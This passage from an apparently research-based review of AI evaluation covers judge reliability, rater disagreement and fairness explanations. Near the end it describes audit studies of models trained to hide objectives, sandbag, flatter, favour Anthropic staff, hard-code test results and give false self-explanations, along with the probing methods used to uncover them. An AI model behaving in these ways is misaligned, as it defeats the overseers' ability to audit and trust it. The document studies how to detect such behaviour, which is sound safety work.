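| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. But it ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and correctly placed both new models above the earlier ones.

In one architecture project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around the model. AI agents are still weak at operating such software, so an AI judge has much the same limitations as the systems it grades.

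This probably also explains why the threshold stopped working. Earlier models' bad work often looked bad, so a judge could reject it on appearance. Newer models can produce work that looks professional but has less obvious faults, and a threshold that worked on the older failures will miss many of these. Anyone who calibrates a judge against human judgments should therefore expect to recalibrate it when the system being evaluated changes.

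An AI could produce work that human evaluators accept and still fail in a job. The index, for example, leaves out projects that need conversation with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to track real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. They make the same point about GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while AI's effects on the economy were still muted.

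### Ranking clinical answers and research proposals

A buyer who only needs to choose between systems might not care about acceptance rates, as long as the ranking is right. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason for optimism about the ranking, but two other studies are less encouraging.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, the June 2026 study in which GPT-5.5 favored its own answers, compared how specialists and machine judges ranked AI tools that answer doctors' questions. The judges usually agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. Average correlations with the specialists' rankings were 0.467 and 0.267, and −0.067 for an ensemble of judges.

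A judge can identify the best system even when its rankings have almost no correlation with those of specialists. Suppose specialists rank five tools A, B, C, D, E, and a judge ranks them A, E, D, C, B. Both put A first, but the Spearman rank correlation is zero because the judge reverses the order of the other four. This may not matter to a hospital that can buy tool A, but the judge's ranking would badly mislead a hospital that can afford only one of the others.

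The ensemble's result is also a reason for caution about panels of judges, because one strongly biased judge can distort the average. A panel therefore needs the same check against experts as a single judge does.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested even harder judgments by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that a human would match them 77% of the time.

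Even the best model got only about 55 of the 92 pairs right, or 60%. Random guessing would get between 37 and 55 right about 95% of the time, so this score is only borderline evidence that the model did better than chance. The evidence that it did worse than people is clearer, because its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, well below the human estimate.

Newer models have not become better at predicting which research idea an experienced researcher would choose to pursue. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three of them. Two scored near chance and one below it. By contrast, newer judges pick out the objectively correct answers in JudgeBench far more reliably than older ones. Better reasoning helps a judge find an error in a proof or a program, but apparently doesn't help it predict researchers' choices.

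### Why some work is easier for machines to judge

A reference answer is more useful to an automated judge when a task has only one right answer. The judge in *LongDS-Bench* had reference answers to data-analysis questions, each with one right number, and it rarely disagreed with human checkers. The judge for the Remote Labor Index also had a reference, the professional's own work, but it still made serious errors. There are many good ways to design a bathroom, so a judge can't reject a design just because it differs from the professional's. Most of the difficulty is in working out whether the difference matters.

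Written criteria help when they turn a broad judgment into facts that a judge can check. Some of the maintainers' objections could become such criteria. A project could write down its formatting and documentation rules, give them to the agent in advance and check them automatically, which would bring the automated score closer to what maintainers accept. Part of METR's gap can therefore probably be closed without better models.

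A written criterion can still be hard to apply. A rubric could reasonably include "The report's main finding follows from the experiment", but to apply that to GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, a judge would have to suspect the output limit, look at the empty answers and realize that they didn't measure ability. The people who graded Epoch's tasks also had a rubric that listed what to look for, and they still needed experience to see whether it was there.

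Experts also use standards they have never fully written down, and sometimes these are just personal preferences. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, which suggests that some decisions depended on who did the review. The experts who compared AI-written research reports for Artiles and colleagues also agreed too rarely to give a machine judge much of a shared standard to match.

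In *TASTE*, people matched the experts' choices 77% of the time, which they could not have done if those choices were arbitrary. The choices follow a real standard that the models haven't learned, even if nobody has turned it into a rubric. When a judge agrees poorly with experts who agree much better with one another, the judge is missing something, but if the experts also disagree among themselves, the question may have no settled answer.

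The last factor is how close the outputs are in quality. Suppose a judge's score for any output is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will prefer the better of two outputs 92% of the time if it is really two points better, but only 64% of the time if it is half a point better. This may partly explain why judges in the clinical study could find the best tool but not order the rest, and why the Remote Labor Index judge could separate new models from old ones. Agreement measured on pairs that differ widely in quality is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do when a developer compares two similar versions of one product.

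More comparisons can reduce random error of this kind, but not the error from a judge that consistently overrates certain work, such as a polished picture with a bad 3D model behind it. With a thousand projects, the Center for AI Safety's judge would have produced a more precise estimate of the acceptance rate, but the estimate would still have been wrong.

Automated judges can also be too strict, so a buyer can't correct their scores simply by lowering them. In the study of business advice by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, the judge gave scores about one point out of five lower than the managers did. The size and direction of the error depend on the task and the judge, and the only way to find them is to have people grade some of the same outputs.

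The résumé company could therefore reasonably use a machine judge to choose between an old version of the screener and a much better new one. But if the judge approves 80% of the summaries, the company shouldn't promise its recruiters that 80% will be usable. It should first ask the recruiters to read a sample and record what they had to correct and how long it took, then repeat this when the vendor changes the underlying model.

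## Whether human evaluators are reliable and fair enough to set the standard

The usual way to check a machine judge is to compare its verdicts with people's, which assumes that the people are right. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method for estimating how often a language model fails treats a human expert as an "oracle" and counts any different verdict from the judge as the judge's error. But experts also contradict one another, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that had already been merged. No judge can match two experts who give the same output opposite labels, and how an evaluator should respond depends on why the experts disagree.

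### Three causes of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, describe three reasons why raters disagree about whether an AI's output is safe. Some raters misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, some instructions are ambiguous, and some raters have different views of what is harmful, shaped by their values and experience. Rater errors call for quality control, ambiguous instructions need to be clarified, and differences in values require a decision about whose views should count. Majority voting, the standard way to settle disagreements, does not distinguish between these causes.

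Suppose the résumé screener's summary calls a 58-year-old applicant "surprisingly energetic," and one of three raters marks this as unfair. The other two may have missed the phrase, thought the instructions covered only factual errors, or judged it harmless. The company would see the same 2–1 vote in each case. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges this problem in its own data, where three raters labeled each post and a 2–1 split could simply mean that one of them misread it.

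Carelessness is the easiest of the three to detect. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the US to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The researchers looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast, for example in under a quarter of the median time, or who gave every conversation the same label. They dropped 19 people, leaving 104.

Such checks can also remove sincere opinions. The researchers dropped 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, but someone who honestly found every conversation safe would also have labeled every conversation the same way. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise takes more work.

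An evaluator can detect an ambiguous rule by asking raters what they think it means, or by rewriting it and checking whether they disagree less. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't tell raters what to do when a text quotes such language to teach about it. Some raters also judge the whole conversation when the instructions ask only about the AI's reply.

Oesterling and colleagues developed a way to find these patterns in labels that raters have already given. They used a language model to help build a list of 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition. Software marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average. They then fit a simple model for each rater that uses the concepts present to predict whether that rater will label a text "unsafe". Comparing two of these models might show that one rater flags any mention of drugs, while another flags drugs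 only alongside instructions for making them. The models predicted labels with over 80% accuracy, but the raters were language models, and people may be less predictable.

Raters who disagree because of their values should do so consistently. A rater who objects to "surprisingly energetic" on principle should also object to similar phrases in other summaries, and keep objecting after the company clarifies the instructions. If other raters with similar experience do the same, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Checking this requires many ratings from each person and some information about their backgrounds. Ambiguity and differences in values can still be hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose view to follow.

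Adding raters fixes only the first problem. The table shows what happens when a company picks raters at random and takes a majority vote. In the first case, each rater independently has a 20% chance of making a careless error. In the second, half of all potential raters misread the instructions in a way that reverses their verdict. In the third, 30% of potential raters object to a phrase.

| Raters per summary | Careless errors: chance of a wrong verdict | Ambiguous instructions: chance of a wrong verdict | Minority objection: chance that the vote upholds it |
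|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 22% |
| 9 | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 50% | 2% |

With more raters, careless errors cancel out as long as they are independent. Misreadings don't cancel out, so adding raters only gives a better estimate of how common they are. Where raters' values differ, a larger panel makes it more certain that the minority will be outvoted.

### When people check a machine's verdict

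Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, and seeing someone else's score first can cause such errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how teachers respond to a wrong mark when they believe it came from an AI, in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Megalokonomou explains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people often defend automated decisions by saying a human will check them, and that the researchers wanted to know whether such checks work.

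The researchers preregistered the experiment by filing their plan in advance. Each of the 1,339 participating teachers in Greece saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list of the right answers, and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, so the recommendation was too harsh. For the others, one answer was right and the fair mark was 2, so the recommendation was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the recommendation came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

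Goulas and colleagues measured what they call the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. It measures accuracy and doesn't compare groups of students. When the recommendation was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points under the human label and 1.6 under the AI label. The difference was 0.20 points, or 14% of the gap under the human label. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raised it to 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so there is probably a real effect, but it could be quite small.

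When the recommendation was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a separate test combining both scenarios found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

The teachers also did poorly when they thought a colleague had given the mark. The harsh recommendation was three points off, and their marks were 1.4 points off on average, even though the list told them which answers were right. With the lenient recommendation, their marks were 1.9 points off. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored on the recommended mark whatever its source. This is plausible, but no group graded the work without a recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap anchoring caused. Some teachers also wrote that marks should reflect a student's illness, learning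 difficulties or home life, so they may not have accepted 8 or 2 as the fair mark. That can't explain the difference between the labels, because the researchers assigned them at random.

The reason teachers deferred to a harsh AI is less clear. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers how they saw the grader, and estimated that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap.) But teachers answered these questions after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying those marks. The paper's explanation also requires teachers to see the AI as more able than a human grader, but elsewhere the paper reports that they saw it as less able in both scenarios. The effect seems real, but the proposed mechanism is only a hypothesis.

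Raters who check a machine judge should give their own scores before they see the judge's. Otherwise their scores may drift toward the machine's, and agreement statistics wouldn't reveal it, because if every rater drifts this way, they will agree more with one another as well as with the machine.

### Whose view a majority vote keeps

Suppose the company asks ten people, three of them over 55, to review 100 summaries. Twenty of the summaries contain phrases like "surprisingly energetic." All three older raters flag all twenty as unfair, and the other seven flag nothing. The company goes by majority vote, and every vote is 7–3 or 10–0 against flagging, so it records none of the summaries as unfair.

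It then tests two machine judges against these labels. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the majority 100% of the time, while one that flags exactly the twenty summaries the older raters objected to agrees 80%. The company would pick the first judge, and all its later evaluations would miss the problem.

The company might not notice anything wrong with the ratings either. On average, any two raters agree on about 91% of summaries. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.17, but the easiest way to raise it is to drop the three older raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, argues that pursuing high agreement scores rewards evaluators for removing raters who see things differently, and that evaluators then mistake the resulting consensus for quality.

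In DICES, the safety labels depended heavily on who set the standard. A trust and safety expert labeled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts verified the labels. The majority of the 104 ordinary raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert considered 30% unsafe that the majority considered safe, and the reverse was true for 4%. A machine judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore look far too strict by the majority's standard. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they are the better standard for whether a chatbot follows those guidelines, but ordinary raters may tell a company more about how users will react.

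Raters' backgrounds affect their ratings. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes research in which people rated identical chatbot responses. Men found the responses less toxic than women did, and black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in them than white and liberal participants did.

Differences between groups of raters can be much smaller than differences between individuals. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images for harm. Agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap was between black and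 white raters, at 0.57. Both gaps shrank, to 0.52 and 0.53, when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image. Knowing a rater's group therefore does little to predict how that person will rate an image, and the size of the group difference depends on the question.

Some groups did share a distinctive view. Rastogi and colleagues found that black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 40% more than with raters outside their group. For black raters aged 28 to 43, the figure was about 30%. Of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, only these two stood out after a correction for multiple testing. Majority voting can therefore erase a consistent minority view, as in the example of the three older raters, but evaluators shouldn't assume that every demographic group has one.

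Expertise doesn't remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to their different professional frameworks and norms rather than to demographics. Hiring psychiatrists from only one school of thought might therefore produce high agreement but miss objections that others would have raised.

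The choice of raters can also determine which system a company picks. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics and rated the responses. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. These differences may partly reflect the different topics people raised in different places, but participants also disagreed about responses to nearly identical questions.

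They then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose models that served the US population better on average than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but non-white people were worse off. No model was most people's favorite. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others.

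### When more than one answer is defensible

Even a single rater may think that two answers are equally reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating forms allow only one answer, so they don't record that the rater also found the other acceptable.

This can lead a company to select the wrong machine judge. Suppose 60 of 100 summaries are clearly fair, 10 are clearly unfair, and 30 could reasonably be called either. Human raters who have to choose label all 30 arguable summaries "fair." Judge A classifies those 30 as clearly fair, so it also answers "fair." Judge B classifies them as arguable but answers "unfair" when it has to choose.

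| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human raters' single answers | 100% | 70% |
| Clearly unfair summaries identified | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Arguable summaries identified | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

If the company wants recruiters to check every summary that someone could reasonably call unfair, Judge B is the right choice, but the agreement test would reject it.

Collecting more answers of the same type won't show how many summaries are arguable. The human raters marked 90 summaries "fair" and 10 "unfair," and those totals would be the same whether 30, 50 or none of the summaries were arguable. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the instructions tell raters how to handle arguable cases, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion are consistent with the same single answers.

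Researchers tested how much it matters when a rating question has more than one defensible answer, using 11 rating tasks and AI judges such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one task about fluent writing, judges that rated a text not fluent would also have accepted "fluent" as an answer between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best judge for this task by one measure of agreement with people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Across the experiments, judges selected by the usual agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with ratings that allowed several answers.

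The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or "tie" for comparisons. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable. This takes more effort, but the researchers found that collecting both kinds of rating on just 100 items worked almost as well as collecting the fuller ratings on every item.

The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody asked the human raters which answers they would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues had only the single answers raters chose, so they simulated a range of possibilities for the other answers raters might have accepted. The experiments show that forcing raters to choose one answer can badly mislead a company, but not how often raters would accept two.

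### What disagreement can tell an evaluator

People who defend human judgment reply that disagreement among raters is often useful information rather than a defect. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reviews research that uses disagreement to learn about the harm being rated and the design of the rating task. On this view, the company can learn something from a 7–3 split that a single label would hide.

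The reply is stronger for some questions than for others. Raters who disagree about whether a summary gives the right employment dates can check the résumé. But whether a phrase is insulting to older applicants depends largely on how older applicants take it, so their reactions are part of what the company is trying to measure. A machine judge can at best predict those reactions. People set the standard in two roles, as fallible judges of fact and as the people whose experience is in question. Carelessness makes them less reliable in both roles, while sincere disagreement is evidence only against the idea that there is one right label.

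Reporting ratings by group has its own risks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that models that predict ratings from demographics can reproduce stereotypes and hide differences within a group, especially when trained on few ratings. The weak group differences in the image study support this concern. Asking several older applicants what they think is safer than using a model to predict their views. Keeping each person's ratings is also safer, because others can then check whether the group agrees.

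Defenders also argue that evaluators can improve human judgment with panels, training and recorded reasons. The evidence is best for panels. In simulations by Kirk and colleagues, representative panels of 100 tended to choose better models for the population than panels of 10, 20 or 50, as expected, since a small panel can easily include several people with unusual tastes. But the panel members rated models separately, and Kirk and colleagues note that people who deliberate together might reach different conclusions.

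None of these studies measured whether training makes raters more reliable. Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers to audit AI marks but didn't test such training. General education is probably no substitute, since the AI label had a clear effect on teachers with postgraduate degrees and on those confident with technology. It had no clear effect on the rest, although the differences between these groups were uncertain.

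Written reasons can help an evaluator see why raters disagree. "I didn't notice the phrase" points to carelessness, "I thought we were only checking facts" to ambiguous instructions, and "people say this to me in interviews" to a difference in experience. Rastogi and colleagues made comments optional and still collected 5,372 from about 32,000 ratings. But reasons take time to write, and Oesterling and colleagues caution that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Like a language model's stated reasoning, a rater's explanation can be a justification after the fact, so evaluators should compare it with how the same person rated similar cases.

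With good records, the company could report that 30% of raters objected to the twenty summaries, including every rater over 55. It would still have to decide whether those objections are enough to change how the screener writes. A majority vote would settle that question without anyone having to defend the decision.

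## Whether explanations help reviewers find unfairness and hidden faults

A recruiter who learns only that a résumé screener rejected someone has little to check. An explanation gives the recruiter something to question, but reviewers with explanations don't necessarily find more unfairness. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found the bias in their hiring models with an ordinary paired audit before they edited any activations.

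In some studies of this question, the reviewers are people looking at a dashboard or chart. In others, the reviewer is an AI agent that audits another model, with or without tools for looking inside it.

### What people see in a fairness dashboard

Verheyden and colleagues built a dashboard whose main page shows which groups an algorithm treats worst. They asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group that fared worst on it. Of these 70 people, 42 named the right group and four named a wrong one. Most of the others gave vague or incomplete answers, such as "gender" instead of "women."

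People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, and those who succeeded were somewhat younger. Participants' scores on a test of how the metrics worked did not predict success, and neither did how well they felt they understood the tool or how demanding they found it. Verheyden and colleagues think people could identify the worst group from the screen without knowing what the metrics measured. That is enough for a first look, but a reviewer who has to decide which metric matters more, or whether a gap is acceptable, would need to understand the metrics.

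The study has no comparison group that worked from a plain table, so it can't show how much the dashboard helped. It also doesn't show that more time would improve people's answers, because careful people may simply take longer.

The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they felt they understood the tool and their test scores was only 0.26, so felt understanding explained about 7% of the variation in scores. It correlated much more strongly (0.51) with people's existing familiarity with fairness metrics, though familiarity had little relation to test scores. A company would probably choose its most confident and experienced people to review a screener, and these results suggest that they need testing too. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short quiz questions into the tool.

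Other studies also find that an explanation can seem clear without being useful. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that label online comments as toxic or not, and explanations that highlight the words that most affected the label. In a small test, six annotators rated how much the labels on 48 comments that mentioned race seemed to depend on racial bias. The researchers had measured this separately by replacing the words for one racial group with words for another and recording how much the model's prediction changed.

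The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.43 with the measured bias when they used the best of six explanation methods, which deletes each word in turn and records the size of the effect. The correlation was −0.08 with the worst method and only 0.12 with the method whose explanations annotators found easiest to interpret.

These figures are rough. With 48 comments, a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.17 to 0.64. The annotators also never rated bias without an explanation, so some of the correlation may come from reading the comments themselves.

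### How a chart can reveal or hide bias

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran a much larger study with 818 people, most of them not experts in machine learning. Participants saw explanations of seven decisions by a model that recommended loans. The model was heavily biased, approving 24% of men in a test set but only 1.4% of women. One of the explanations compared a man and a woman who got different decisions even though all their other inputs were identical.

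The researchers first compared six common types of chart. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this relationship. People who understood the explanations better were more likely to think the model was biased, and those who thought so trusted it less. Explanations of a model this unfair should lower people's trust in it.

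Three controlled experiments then tested whether changing the explanation or the model would change people's reactions. The table gives each effect in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| State each feature's influence instead of leaving people to infer it | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
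| Use a more complex chart for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The most worrying result concerns the complex chart, which added pop-up graphs of how the decision would change with different inputs. With these graphs, people understood the model about as well as with a simpler chart, but they noticed less bias and trusted the model more. A vendor could make a biased screener look fairer by adding similar graphs, perhaps without meaning to. The effect is small, though, and participants' own interests seem to have mattered more. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when people expected the model to approve them, or agreed that it would be right to refuse them. The résumé company should therefore be wary of relying only on reviewers the screener would have picked.

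Perceiving bias is not quite the same as detecting it. One question was whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, so a person could answer yes after seeing "sex" in the list of inputs, without comparing any decisions. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included age and sex. A résumé screener might have neither input but penalize membership of a women's football club. A chart could show that penalty clearly, and a reviewer could still miss its connection to sex.

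### A bias chart for parole decisions

Noticing bias is only useful if it changes what people do. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing people a chart of an AI's bias made their own decisions fairer, but most of this improvement could come from how the study counted decisions.

Forty-eight people in the US decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers assigned the same histories to black and white candidates and to men and women, so that half of every group had reoffended. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and which inputs contributed to the bias.

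The researchers calculated each participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates and took the absolute difference. They did the same for men and women. The last row of the table shows the average gap expected if nobody had any bias and everyone was right 60% of the time.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
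| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Average gap from chance alone | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |

Chance produces such large gaps because each person made so few decisions. With eight decisions, only four concern black candidates and four concern white ones. Someone who gets three of the four right for one group and two of the four right for the other has a gap of 25 points. Taking absolute values means that a gap in one person's decisions can't cancel an opposite gap in another's. If n is the number of decisions about each group, the expected gap is approximately

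0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n),

which halves when n rises from 4 to 16.

The racial gap was 15.5 points smaller when participants decided with the chart than when they decided alone, and chance accounts for 13 of those points. None of the observed gaps is larger than an unbiased group of people would produce. The chart has no visible benefit over plain AI advice, since the racial gap is about 2.5 points below the chance figure in both conditions. That small difference could be sampling error, or it could arise because every group had the same share of reoffenders, so a participant who denied parole to nearly everyone would be about equally accurate for all groups.

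Daish and colleagues anticipated the problem. Before the study, they ran a simulation with synthetic data and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not have a significant effect. They also varied the order of the conditions across participants. They had a good reason to use absolute gaps, because one person's bias against black candidates would otherwise cancel another's bias against white candidates.

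These replies are not enough to support the result. Varying the order controls for practice and fatigue, but everyone still made four times as many decisions with the chart as alone. The simulation's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which the unequal numbers of decisions alone produce most of the fall. A fairer test would use the same number of decisions in every condition, or compare each gap with the gap expected by chance in that condition.

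The study also found that, on average, 45% of a person's parole denials were correct when they decided alone, compared with 53% with AI advice and 63% with the chart, although overall accuracy stayed the same. Small numbers may explain this increase. If half of all candidates reoffend and people are right 60% of the time, more than half of their combined denials must be correct. The 45% average is therefore probably low because some people denied parole to few or none of their eight candidates, which makes individual percentages unreliable.

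Even a sound positive result could have shown at most that a warning about bias makes people more careful, because the researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. The advice was right exactly half the time for every group, and the amount of bias each chart showed was random, so participants could not have used the chart to catch biased advice. Participants also rated usability lower with the chart (65.2 out of 100) than when deciding alone (75.8).

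### Searching for behavior that a model hides

Unfair treatment is easier to find when a reviewer knows which groups to compare. A language model can have faults that nobody has thought to look for, and asking the model may not reveal them. Researchers study how to find such faults by training a fault into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access to the model looked for the hidden objective, and three found it. In another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Both results suggest that people can benefit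 from more access than a chat window gives, but with so few teams it is hard to separate the value of access from the skill of the auditors.

Human auditors are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They trained every version not to confess its behavior. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the behavior.

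The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were all black-box methods that change how the auditor prompts the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the answer. These methods did not help when the auditor had to write all the prompts itself. When a second AI model generated a varied set of prompts, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

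The white-box tools were less useful. They included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that can be labeled with concepts, and an activation oracle, a separate model that answers questions about activations. Across five white-box tools, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the same tools made the auditor slightly worse than with chat alone.

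One of the hidden behaviors was unfair treatment, in which the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this with chat, and no white-box tool helped. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the auditor found the favoritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

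Useful evidence did not always lead the auditor to a correct answer. In a model that cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another tool pushed models toward honesty, but the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on those. It succeeded only 22.3% of the time with this tool.

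This comparison may be unfair to the white-box tools, because the most successful black-box methods used a second model to help with the prompts. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and a more capable auditor might make better use of internal evidence.

### When a model's own explanation is false

Black-box methods do well partly because an auditor can often get a model to describe its own behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that description is missing or false. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labeled inputs. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those inputs. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation that named entirely different inputs.

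An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the auditor's accuracy.

| Information in addition to ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
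| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Gradient attribution measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each input, and relevance patching refines it. When the model's explanations were true, asking the model for them worked best. When they were missing or false, the two gradient methods gave the auditor an advantage of about 3 to 5 percentage points, while other ways of looking inside the model gave no reliable benefit.

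The advantage was larger for identifying which inputs the model uses, the question a fairness reviewer would care about most. When models gave no explanation, relevance patching raised a score for naming the right inputs from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predicting decisions is harder because the auditor also has to learn the exact cutoffs. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores mostly reflected whether an input affected the decision, while the scores from several other tools mostly reflected which input it was, whether or not the rule used it.

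Pando's findings are consistent with AuditBench's, since sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in either study and AuditBench did not test gradient attribution. Pando's condition with false explanations resembles the hiring tests in which models' written reasoning left out race and gender. However, Pando used small models with neatly labeled inputs, and the auditor could not choose which decisions to see. An auditor who could change one input at a time would learn directly which inputs matter, so some of gradient attribution's advantage might disappear.

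### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Planted behavior may be unusually easy to see inside a model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behavior that arose on its own. An AI investigator read models' responses to real prompts, looked for something unexpected, and edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, when Gemma 3 27B explained a function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, it wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

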